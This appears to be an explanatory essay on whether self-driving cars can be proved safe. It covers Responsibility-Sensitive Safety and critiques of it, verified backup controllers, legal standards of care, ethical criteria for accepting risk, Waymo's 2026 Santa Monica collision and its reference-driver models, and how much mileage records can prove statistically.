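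Once a situation becomes dangerous, each driver must make a "proper response" (the paper's term), which depends on whether the sideways or the following distance became unsafe last. If two cars were side by side and one drifted, both must stop moving towards each other. If one car was following another and the gap shrank, the rear car may do anything during a short response time except accelerate beyond a stated limit. It must then brake at a stated rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than a stated maximum.

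The fifth rule adds a duty towards people who drive badly. If another driver isn't responding properly and a collision is coming, the car must swerve or brake harder, as long as this doesn't break its duties to anyone else.

### The safe following distance

The required gap behind another vehicle is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if that is negative. It comes from imagining the worst case that the model allows, in which the front car brakes as hard as it may while the rear car is still speeding up.

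- vᵣρ is the distance the rear car covers at its speed vᵣ during the response time ρ.
- ½aρ² is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates at a during that time.
- (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b_min) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached, if it brakes at only b_min, the weakest braking the rule permits.
- v_f²/(2b_max) is the distance the front car covers while braking from its speed v_f at b_max, the hardest braking the rule permits. The formula subtracts it because the front car doesn't stop on the spot.

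Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The four terms are 12.5, 0.25, 84.5 and 39.1 metres, so the gap must be at least 58 metres. This is a little more than the 50 metres given at this speed by the two-second rule, which Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* mentions as the human equivalent.

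If the road is slippery and the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², its braking distance doubles to 169 metres and the required gap grows to 143 metres. If the front car's braking were halved too, 104 metres would be enough, but the rear car would have to verify that the front car wasn't on a dry patch.

### Why a car that responds properly never runs into the car ahead

The proof works by induction, which means showing that a property holds at the start and that if it holds at one stage, it also holds at the next. In a single lane where no car reverses, the rear car can't have run into anyone before it first moves. The rule lets it set off only when the gap is safe.

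If the gap between the two cars is safe and stays safe, they cannot collide, because the gap has to become unsafe before it can reach zero. If the gap instead shrinks to the safe distance, the rear car by definition still has room to respond, brake and stop without touching the car ahead, even if that car brakes at the maximum rate. The rear car therefore either restores the gap or stops and stays stopped until the gap is safe. In both cases the gap is safe again, and the same argument applies from that moment.

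This addresses one of Fraichard's conditions for avoiding collisions, that a robot must look ahead without any time limit. An RSS car doesn't need to predict anything beyond the next stop. It checks the present gap, and the induction covers the rest of the journey.

The argument also has to hold when a car has many neighbours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the duties so that they can't conflict. Each neighbour limits how fast the car may accelerate or how gently it may brake, and a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached quickly from behind, it might have to speed up for one neighbour and brake for another. The proof would then have to account for all the vehicles together.

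The paper then derives its "utopia" result, that no collisions occur if every road user responds properly. The researchers extend this to road users hidden from one another, arguing that whoever blocks the view must also be responding properly to both of them. As written, this argument assumes the obstruction is another road user, although the paper's examples of obstructions include a building.

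Utopia implies that if a collision does occur, somebody must have broken a rule or an assumption, which makes it more useful for explaining collisions than for forecasting their absence. An RSS car can still crash because of what ordinary drivers around it do, but it should never be the one that broke the rule. Whether it can follow the rules depends on the numbers in the formula.

### When the numbers are wrong

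*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) finds that the physics of the following-distance rule holds up for ordinary cases, but that a car on a real road doesn't know the values to put into the formula. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, paid for this outside check, and one of the three researchers worked at Intel.

The rear car's own braking is uncertain because it depends on the grip between tyre and road, which engineers express as a coefficient of friction. If the coefficient is 0.3, a car can brake at about 2.9 m/s² on a level road but at only about 2.0 m/s² on a 10 per cent descent, because gravity pulls it forward. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car and have less left for stopping it. Hot or wet brakes and worn tyres reduce braking further. Knowing the road's average grip isn't enough, because the car ahead may brake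 in a cleared wheel track while the car behind has its tyres on ice half a metre to the side.

The front car's braking ability is even harder to know, because its owner may have fitted better brakes or stickier tyres. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles aren't designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that some on public roads probably can. The 8 m/s² in the example above is below even the usual 1 g limit.

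These errors can cause serious crashes. Suppose the car keeps the 58-metre gap because its software assumes it will brake at 4 m/s², but the road allows only 2. If the car ahead makes the worst-case stop, the rear car hits it at about 41 mph. If the rear car brakes as expected but the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the impact is at about 18 mph. The theorem is still true in both cases, but the actual braking falls outside its assumptions.

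Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars have stopped. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, which is enough if the front car has the stronger brakes. If the rear car instead brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, with the other values as before, the formula gives a required gap of zero because the rear car stops so much sooner. But the rear car needs a gap of about 1.9 metres, because it gains on the front car while it is still reacting. The original proof is correct, since it includes the condition that the front car's maximum braking exceeds the rear car's minimum. However, an engineer using the formula for a car with strong brakes could easily overlook that condition, and Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected version.

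There are also events that no choice of values covers. The car ahead may hit a fallen boulder and stop almost instantly, or slide backwards down an icy hill. A lorry may spill its load, such as the slime eels Koopman and colleagues mention, and make the road slippery while the vehicle is braking. Another driver may cut in so closely that the gap is too short from the start.

The obvious solution is to choose cautious values. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 m/s under a range of braking limits, again assuming a half-second response time. Some of their results are below.

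| Braking the rear car can count on | Gap if the front car can brake at up to 0.3 g | Gap if the front car can brake at up to 1 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g (ice) | 621 m | 695 m |
| 0.3 g | 26 m | 100 m |
| 0.6 g | 2 m | 41 m |

A car that always allowed for ice would leave a gap of well over half a kilometre to the car ahead, even on a dry summer road. Even the 143-metre gap in the earlier example would cause problems in traffic. At 25 m/s, a lane of five-metre cars with that gap carries about 600 cars an hour, compared with about 1,400 with a 58-metre gap. Human drivers would also keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to drop back each time.

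Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognize that the values may differ between wet and dry roads. They want regulators to set them, since the values define what drivers may assume about each other. Regulation would settle what a car may assume about the vehicle in front, but it wouldn't measure the car's own grip on the road.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small sets of conditions, which they call micro-ODDs. One might be dry, flat road at 54 to 56 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. Each has its own limits and its own proof, so the car can follow closely on a dry road and leave a larger gap near a bridge on a freezing morning. The car would estimate its conditions from weather data, maps and perhaps an occasional test of its brakes. If the conditions fit none of the sets, it would make a defensive manoeuvre such as stopping.

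This is a sensible design, but Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that it still leaves uncertainty about whether the car has picked the right set. The car is provably safe if it has judged the road correctly, which it does with some probability. The developer can therefore offer the public a probability bound.

### What exactly has been proved?

Ichiro Hasuo, a computer scientist in Tokyo, restated RSS in formal logic, which makes it easier to separate what is proved from what is assumed. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), each rule pairs a condition that the car can check immediately from current speeds and positions with a proper response. The rule must ensure that if the condition holds and the car carries out the response, there is no collision and the car follows RSS's five principles while responding.

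The two requirements support each other, as in a contract. A proof of safety has to assume that other road users behave responsibly, and they can assume the same of the car only if its own response is responsible. Hasuo also leaves out freak events, such as a comet hitting the car in front and stopping it instantly, reasoning that nobody would blame the following car for that crash.

Hasuo proves the first requirement for the following-distance rule as a theorem. For the second, he gives only an argument that he acknowledges is informal, because principles like "don't cut in recklessly" have no exact definition. This seriously limits the claims about blame that RSS can support. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the responsible party as whoever failed to respond properly, which makes a car that responds properly blameless by definition. Mathematics cannot determine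 whether anyone else would agree that the car is blameless.

The following-distance rule covers only two cars going the same way in one lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend their definitions to junctions, car parks and pedestrians, but Hasuo points out that each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, and that there are a huge number of scenarios. A journey is provably free of collisions only if, at every moment, some rule's condition holds or its response is under way. Nobody can show that a list of rules is complete for an open context. Hasuo still thinks the work is worthwhile, because a proved rule stays proved and the collection can only grow, but he calls it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents.

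### A verified backup for an unverified driver

The proofs so far concern an ideal car that always obeys the rules. The software in a real ADS includes neural networks, and proving that such software will always obey them is extremely hard. Engineers can avoid the need for that proof by using the simplex architecture, which has three parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody fully understands, does the ordinary driving. A simple backup controller can do little except carry out proper responses. A switch monitors the safety condition, hands control to the backup when the condition is about to fail, and returns control to the advanced controller once there is a margin again.

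This approach is appealing because the proof doesn't have to cover the neural network. However badly the network drives, the switch hands control to the backup while the backup can still prevent a collision.

In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) developed a logic for proving this and applied it to a car that has to cross traffic lanes and stop at a chosen point on the shoulder. They used two backups, one that tries to reach the stopping point safely and one that only avoids collisions. They proved a strong and a weak guarantee for this arrangement.

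| | What the proof promises | What it assumes about other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | No collision, and the car reaches its stopping point | They keep a constant speed |
| Weak | No collision, but perhaps no arrival | They may change speed within set limits, but those behind keep a safe distance |

When somebody brakes unexpectedly, the car is no longer guaranteed to arrive, but it is still guaranteed not to collide. The two controllers could pass control back and forth forever, so Eberhart and colleagues limit the number of switches or set a minimum time between them.

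The researchers tested the design in simulation, with a research planner from Mazda as the advanced controller, and recorded no collisions. In one run, another vehicle braked while the car was speeding up to merge. The collision-avoiding backup took over and slowed the car, then the other backup resumed the merge and reached the stopping point. When the same vehicle braked for longer, the car merged behind another vehicle instead of in front of it. These runs help check that the program matches the proof, but they can't test the assumptions, because the researchers decided how the simulated drivers would behave.

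Eberhart and colleagues write that controllers backed by logical proofs "never go wrong", which is true of a controller in the model. On the road, the switch compares distances measured by the car's sensors, so if the sensors miss a pedestrian, nothing triggers it. A backup of this kind would probably not have saved Elaine Herzberg in Tempe if it had relied on the same software, which placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. The backup also needs brakes that deliver the force assumed in the proof. In any scenario without a proved rule, Hasuo suggests simply letting the advanced controller do its best.

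### The 2024 argument over provably safe cars

In 2024 a post on the forum LessWrong argued that developers could build a car that provably doesn't cause accidents. The post, now titled *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, took cars as a test case in a wider dispute about whether proofs can make AI systems safe. Its plan combined the pieces above. The car would run on a verified software core, its sensors would have measured failure rates, and provable code would block any neural network command that broke the RSS rules.

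The plan's defender argued that safety among many people has to mean that each participant follows rules that minimise foreseeable danger. Critics of such proposals often miss that safety can't mean no harm ever occurs, because then a machine could be safe only by controlling everybody else.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied in the comment thread *proveably safe self driving cars*. He thought the plan followed standard safety engineering, which handles known hazards well. But a car also has to recognise when it has met something unfamiliar, and it has to predict the behaviour of toddlers, kangaroos and people riding devices that nobody has invented yet. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He suggested adding "modulo assumptions" (leaving the assumptions aside) to the name of the field, and measuring progress by how much researchers could reduce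 the assumptions. The post's author agreed and changed the title.

The post had originally said that if everyone followed the rules, the cars would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". A much less friendly commenter, Oliver, called this plainly false, because the road might be more slippery than the car estimated, or the software might misread the lane layout even with working sensors. He thought the theorem was about a toy world and that the post had skipped the hard part, which was connecting it to real streets. He first said, wrongly, that RSS ignores pedestrians, but later conceded that the paper covers them, though he thought only in passing.

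The author replied that the claim had always been about causing accidents, changed "have" to "cause", and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes. The author considered slippery roads a matter for ordinary engineering analysis and failure rates.

The change of verb answers only some of Oliver's examples, such as the pedestrian who leaps into the road. It doesn't answer the example of ice, because a car that fails to brake at the required rate and hits the vehicle ahead has caused a crash by any definition, including the one in RSS. It is reasonable to leave that problem to engineering analysis, but such analysis produces failure rates, and a guarantee that depends on failure rates only limits the probability of causing a crash. The post itself describes its result as "provably bounded risk" at one point, which is more defensible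 than the claim in its title.

Another commenter doubted that the gate on the neural network would work, because either it would block so much that the car couldn't drive well, or nobody could prove that what it let through was safe. The author expected the gate to be fairly simple, since a car that stays in its lane mostly has to limit its speed. The author thought the fifth rule would be the hardest to check, but that a car could generally avoid fault without it. That last point conflicts with the RSS paper, which holds a car responsible if it doesn't take an available and permitted escape, because it hasn't responded properly. Neither side had evidence about whether the gate could allow good driving and still be proved safe. The table of following distances suggests that the commenter's worry is justified when the car's grip is uncertain, and exaggerated on a dry road.

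### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Proofs of this kind are useful after a crash. Hasuo expects people to use RSS to decide liability, and the car's records would make that much easier than it is with human drivers. Investigators could check whether the gap was long enough and whether the car braked on time and hard enough. If the car followed the rule and still crashed, one of the proof's assumptions must have failed, and engineers could check each one. They might find, for example, that the brakes delivered 2 m/s² instead of 4, and correct that fault.

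The way RSS assigns responsibility follows from its definitions, and some of the results are odd.

| What went wrong | Who is responsible under RSS |
|---|---|
| The car's tyres gripped less than its software assumed, and it hit the vehicle ahead | The car |
| Its sensors missed a vehicle in plain view | The car |
| The driver ahead braked harder than the stated maximum | The driver ahead |
| The driver ahead swerved around a stopped vehicle, and the car hit it | Perhaps neither party to the collision |
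| A pedestrian crossed against a red light, too close for the car to stop | The pedestrian |

The driver who braked too hard may have done so to avoid a child, and few people would blame her for being hit from behind. The pedestrian's case is more troubling. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a car with a green light may pass someone waiting at a crossing at normal speed. If that person steps out 10 metres ahead, as in the earlier example, a car travelling at just under 20 mph stops in time, but one at 30 mph hits them. RSS still holds the faster car blameless because it followed the rule.

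In the top two rows, the car broke the rule and a crash followed, so the guarantee fails. The proof can't rule out these crashes because it assumes that the car measures the gap correctly and that its brakes deliver the required force. A developer can make both failures rarer, but has to use road data to measure how often they happen.

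## How does striving to do no harm differ from promising no accidents?

By law, a learner driver must drive with reasonable care, but she doesn't have to prove that she will never cause a crash. If she takes that care and somebody still gets hurt, she generally isn't legally at fault. A developer can accept the same kind of obligation on behalf of a car by committing to how the car will drive. A single collision then doesn't automatically show that the developer has failed. But a commitment to try can mean almost nothing, because anyone can claim to have tried.

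### Care and results in law

French lawyers distinguish an obligation of means from an obligation of result. A doctor ordinarily has to treat a patient properly, whether or not the treatment cures him, whereas a haulier who contracts to deliver a piano has to deliver it. English and American courts draw a similar line between negligence and strict liability. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant only has to show that the defendant caused the harm, however careful the defendant was.

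The outcome alone does not show whether someone took care. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and injured a woman in the road. Batsmen had hit a ball that far only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. Conversely, a driver who runs a red light on an empty street harms nobody but has still driven carelessly.

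The legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain is a "careful and competent" driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this idea to self-driving cars. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that these cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that they make British roads safer.

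The draft principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set the performance of careful and competent drivers as the minimum standard. The principles are mostly about conduct. A car should obey traffic law, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and stay within the limits of its design. The government calls it unrealistic to expect zero collisions.

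In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, proposed three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a "fault accident", and anything safer than the average driver. The second is close to a promise never to cause such an accident. Everyone the Commissions consulted agreed that autonomous vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some of them wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

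The British government reasons that if each car behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is the weakest step in the scheme, because an examiner can check before a car goes on the road that it slows for a queue of parked vehicles, but no test includes situations that nobody thought of. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring the government to monitor the fleet's performance on the road and report on it every year.

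### What a planner may do

Engineers face the same choice when they write instructions for a planner. No action on a live road is absolutely safe, so a planner has to compare risks.

Suppose a car is approaching a row of parked vans at 30 mph with another vehicle close behind it. The figures below are hypothetical and use a severity scale on which a death counts as 100 and a mild rear-end collision as 1.

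| Action | Pedestrians hit, per million passes | Severity of each | Rear-end collisions, per million passes | Severity of each | Expected harm, per million passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to 30 mph | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 401 |
| Slow smoothly to 12 mph | 5 | 2 | 30 | 1 | 40 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | 600 | 1 | 600 |

A planner that allowed no risk would refuse all three actions. One that minimised the number of collisions would keep to 30 mph, which leads to 21 collisions per million passes, compared with 35 for slowing down. Only a planner that minimised harm would slow down, because most of the extra collisions are mild and the ones that slowing down prevents are severe.

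The result also depends on whose harm the planner counts. If it counted only harm to its own passengers, it would again keep to 30 mph, since hitting a pedestrian rarely injures anyone inside the car. Slowing down protects the pedestrian but puts the driver behind at some risk. That is fairly easy to justify, because the driver behind is protected by a seat belt and the body of the car, and can remove most of the risk by keeping a proper distance.

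Minimising harm can't be the planner's only instruction either, because the car would do least harm by never leaving the depot. A planner also has to give some weight to making the journey. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this kind of trade-off, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A person is negligent if they leave out a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Slowing for the vans costs perhaps six seconds a pass, or about 1,700 hours over a million passes. It prevents 361 units of harm, which on this scale is equivalent to between three and four deaths. Few people would think that too high a price. Slowing to walking pace could prevent at most the remaining 10 units of harm to pedestrians, and would probably cause more rear-end collisions. Courts seldom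 have figures as neat as these, but they weigh the same things.

Careful human drivers accept some risk, unlike a planner that allows none. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a computer model of how people avoid crashes. They found that if the modelled driver considers everything other vehicles could physically do, it becomes overly cautious and may swerve away from a car merely driving in the next lane. They therefore made it expect others to follow the rules until one visibly breaks them.

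Care of this kind involves conduct that an observer can recognise:

- The car slows where something blocks its view.
- It leaves room for other people's mistakes. Schumann and colleagues' modelled driver tries to avoid following so closely that a crash could become unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.
- It brakes even when it can no longer avoid a collision. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so hitting something at 20 mph instead of 30 removes more than half of it. Uber's test car in Tempe lacked this behaviour.
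- When its software is unsure, it slows down and, if necessary, stops somewhere safe. The middle of a junction doesn't count, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

### When is it permissible to put someone at risk?

Hand's formula adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. This omission is serious because every car journey puts strangers at risk without their consent. If only the total mattered, a company could expose one neighbourhood to extra danger whenever people elsewhere gained more. An absolute right not to bear risks that others create would prevent this, but nobody could then drive.

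The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looked for a position between these extremes in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and argues that it can be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ordinary driving fits this fairly well. A woman who walks to work bears a risk from drivers, but she also relies on buses, deliveries and ambulances, and she may drive at weekends.

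A driverless taxi meets Hansson's criterion less clearly. A child on the pavement may never ride in one and gets none of the revenue, but she gains if it is less likely to hit her than the human driver it replaces. A positive risk balance doesn't ensure this, because it concerns only total harm. The British draft principles address this problem by telling developers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The word "disproportionate" still permits some increase, which Hansson's criterion would allow only if that group gained enough in other ways.

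The child may well be better off with careful robotaxis than with today's traffic, but not better off than on a street closed to cars. Hansson's criterion doesn't by itself determine which comparison is fair.

Many governments now hold that no death on the road is acceptable. Sweden's parliament adopted this aim, called Vision Zero, in 1997. It seeks to eliminate deaths and serious injuries but doesn't require an end to collisions. Engineers who follow it may replace a crossroads with a roundabout because people will still make mistakes there but will hit each other at lower speeds and shallower angles.

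About 200 people a year still die on Swedish roads, but this doesn't refute Vision Zero, because it is an aim and not a forecast. The aim is useful as long as people can tell whether they are getting closer to it. In its road safety strategy, the British government similarly says that human error is inevitable but deaths and serious injuries are not. It aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65 per cent by 2035. If it meets that target exactly, 35 people will still be killed or seriously injured for every 100 in the baseline years, an outcome the government can expect without approving of it.

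At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, whether society would accept "a death potentially caused by a robot" if robotaxis reduced deaths overall. The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death* reports her answer, "I think that society will." She added that society needed to hold companies to a high enough standard. Of fatal crashes, she said that inside the company "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when.' And we plan for them." Many people took this forecast to mean that she had given up the aim of doing no harm.

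The remark struck many people as callous, according to the Daily Dot. In Witherite Law Group's *Fatalities Are Not Acceptable*, the lawyer Amy Witherite called it "deeply disturbing" that a business would present a death as acceptable for the sake of innovation. Her firm represents crash victims, so it has an interest here. Futurism's *Waymo CEO Says Society Is Ready* called the remark "mask-off utilitarian discourse" but found the logic hard to dispute.

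The forecast that a fatal crash will happen is sound. If a fleet drove a billion miles a year and caused one death per billion miles on average, the chance of at least one death would be 63 per cent in the first year and 95 per cent within three. Preparing for a fatal crash is part of taking care. Witherite's criticism is also imprecise about what Mawakana said, because predicting that society will accept a death is different from calling the death acceptable. But a company that earns money from a risk is badly placed to announce that the people who bear it will accept it. In Hansson's view, they have reason to accept the risk only if the arrangement is fair to them.

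### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary facts come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on 3 March. At about 8.30 am the car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went towards its front and ran into the road through the gap behind a large SUV.

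The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. It braked and struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and later reported minor injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company said its peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. That difference matters a great deal to a child because a car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the energy it has at 17 mph, while at 14 mph it has about two-thirds.

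#### How the modelled driver reacts

Waymo doesn't name the model in its statement, but it was probably NIEON, which the company had used for years. The name stands for a driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict".

Applying NIEON starts with determining when such a driver would react. In a laboratory, a researcher can start a clock when a light comes on, but traffic rarely has such a clear signal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that the clock can start when the driver first sees evidence that contradicts their expectations. The modelled driver then responds as that evidence builds up. In Santa Monica, a driver would have expected the gap between the queuing vehicles to stay empty, so the first glimpse of the girl would have started the clock.

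The modelled driver then brakes, with the deceleration rising at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum (*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023). The driver can also swerve. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that the model works out what would happen if the driver only braked, swerved left or swerved right, and keeps the best result. A real driver has to choose without knowing how each attempt would end.

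That makes NIEON a demanding standard for reactions. Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, point out that no human driver matches it, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the risk of serious injury fell by 84 per cent when NIEON replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's surprising action.

Waymo's claim about Santa Monica is plausible. If the car and the modelled human both braked at 7 m/s², the impact-speed formula implies that the car braked for about 3.6 metres before impact and the human would have braked for 1.3. At 17 mph, a car covers the extra 2.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. A computer could easily gain that much time, since Schumann and colleagues allow 0.2 seconds just for moving a foot between the pedals. But the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include an impact speed, so both impact speeds in the comparison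 come from Waymo.

#### Would a careful driver have gone slower?

The comparison covers only what happened after the girl appeared. Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" presumably means that the modelled human was also driving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have already been going slower when she appeared.

A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking at a given rate over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. Here that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253, in miles per hour squared, so a car that began braking at the same spot and at the same rate would have stopped in time from any speed up to 15.9 mph. A slower car would also have arrived later, and the girl might already have been out of its path, since she was running from the car's left and it struck her near its right headlight.

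This calculation is simplified and relies on Waymo's own figures, but it seriously weakens the company's comparison as evidence of careful driving. Slowing by 2 mph might have prevented a collision that Waymo says superhuman reactions only made less severe.

The right speed is easy to pick afterwards, so a fair test has to use what the car could have detected beforehand. There were plenty of warning signs, including the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles that the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), noted nearby. On 28 January, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It said it would also examine whether the car obeyed speed limits and what it did after the impact.

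*NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, an article on the local news site Santa Monica Next, argued that the car had probably been speeding moments before the crash, because school zones have a 15 mph limit. The NTSB places the crash about 40 feet beyond the end of the 15 mph zone, where the limit was 25 mph. The car could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph by accelerating gently, at roughly 1 m/s². Its speed at the crash therefore doesn't show that it broke the limit, though it may have. Even if it obeyed the limit, it may not have driven carefully, since a careful driver often goes slower than the limit.

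A newer model, ReD (short for Reference Driver), might eventually help answer that question. Schumann and colleagues developed it at Waymo and Delft University of Technology, and Waymo (2026) introduced it in June. ReD follows many possible futures for another vehicle and adds up the surprise when events depart from the driver's expectations. Once the total passes a threshold, the modeled driver drops the current plan and chooses the best of a limited number of new ones. Waymo says NIEON focuses on when a person would react, whereas ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates danger and stays out of it.

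Schumann and colleagues have not yet shown that ReD can judge a case like Santa Monica. They tested it on a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane and a car failing to give way at a junction. They adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in the first two situations, then tested it on the third without further changes. All three involve another vehicle. An earlier model from the same line of research dealt with blocked views, so the approach could probably be extended to a child hidden by a queue.

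The official investigations may settle more than the models can. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary facts. On 9 November, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the collision but gave no outcome.

### Why trying is not enough

If a developer promises only to strive to do no harm, it can say after any crash that it did its best. English law has rejected this excuse from human drivers. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a woman on her third driving lesson hit a lamp post and injured her instructor. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning accepted that a learner may be doing his best, but wrote that "his incompetent best is not good enough". The court held her to the standard of a competent and experienced driver.

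The same reasoning applies to a company. Its engineers may be sincere and their problem may be very hard, but the people on the street need the car to drive well. To hold the company to that, somebody has to set a standard of conduct before a crash happens, and the standard must be precise enough that a car can fail it.

A posted speed limit is the simplest example. In October NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limits in active school zones. The evidence is thin, just three links to video footage, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. But anyone with the car's records could check the complaint, even if there had been no crash.

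The rule on stopping for school buses is just as clear. Waymo tried to solve the problem with a software fix after its cars had passed buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is now investigating because most of the known violations came after the company said every affected car had the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

RSS amounts to a formal duty of care, and investigators can compare the safe distances it sets with a car's records. Other parts of careful driving are harder to check. The British draft principles are much looser than RSS. An examiner couldn't use a requirement to respond to hazards "proactively" to decide whether 17 mph beside a school queue is a pass or a fail. In discussions held for the government, members of the public often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous.

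Regulators are trying to make the aim of doing no harm more definite. British driving-test and vehicle-approval officials have adapted driving examiners' framework into a set of behaviours for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Assessments like these are more valuable than a company's account of its own efforts because outside officials compare the car's behaviour with standards for human driving.

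A developer could also publish specific limits for its cars, and whether they kept to those limits would not depend on how hard the company had tried. If Waymo had stated in advance that its cars would pass a queue outside a school at no more than 15 mph, its records for 23 January would have shown a breach. If it had stated 20 mph, they would have shown compliance, and parents and regulators could have argued, ideally beforehand, about whether 20 mph was careful enough.

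A reference driver such as NIEON can also serve as a standard. Kusano and colleagues say that it isn't practical for the car to beat NIEON in every variation of every scenario. Waymo therefore groups the scenarios by type of conflict and type of road user, and requires comparable or better results for each group. This prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists, but the car can still pass while doing worse than an attentive human in a situation where somebody gets hurt.

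Waymo built both the car and the model used to judge it. It has released ReD's research code under a licence that lets outside researchers run and test the model non-commercially. They would also need a detailed record of a collision to apply the model to it, and much of that record belongs to Waymo for a crash like the one in Santa Monica.

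## How much can a driving record prove?

A driving record can disprove the promise that a car will never cause an accident, and researchers have found likely counterexamples. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would probably or possibly have reported to the police. They judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in five crashes and possibly in another five.

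No driving record can prove that a vehicle will never cause an accident. A record can only help estimate an upper limit on how often the vehicle crashes, and the rarer the crash, the more miles are needed to establish that limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. It may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. If deaths occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

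P(no deaths) = e^(−λn).

If the true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After n miles with no deaths, a statistician can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

In 2023, US roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n as about 238 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse than the national average. With one death it would need about 376 million miles, and with three, about 615 million.

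The test is hard to pass even for a good fleet. A fleet twice as safe as the average would still be expected to have 1.5 deaths in 238 million miles, and would have only a 22 per cent chance of having none. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a fleet is worse than human drivers.

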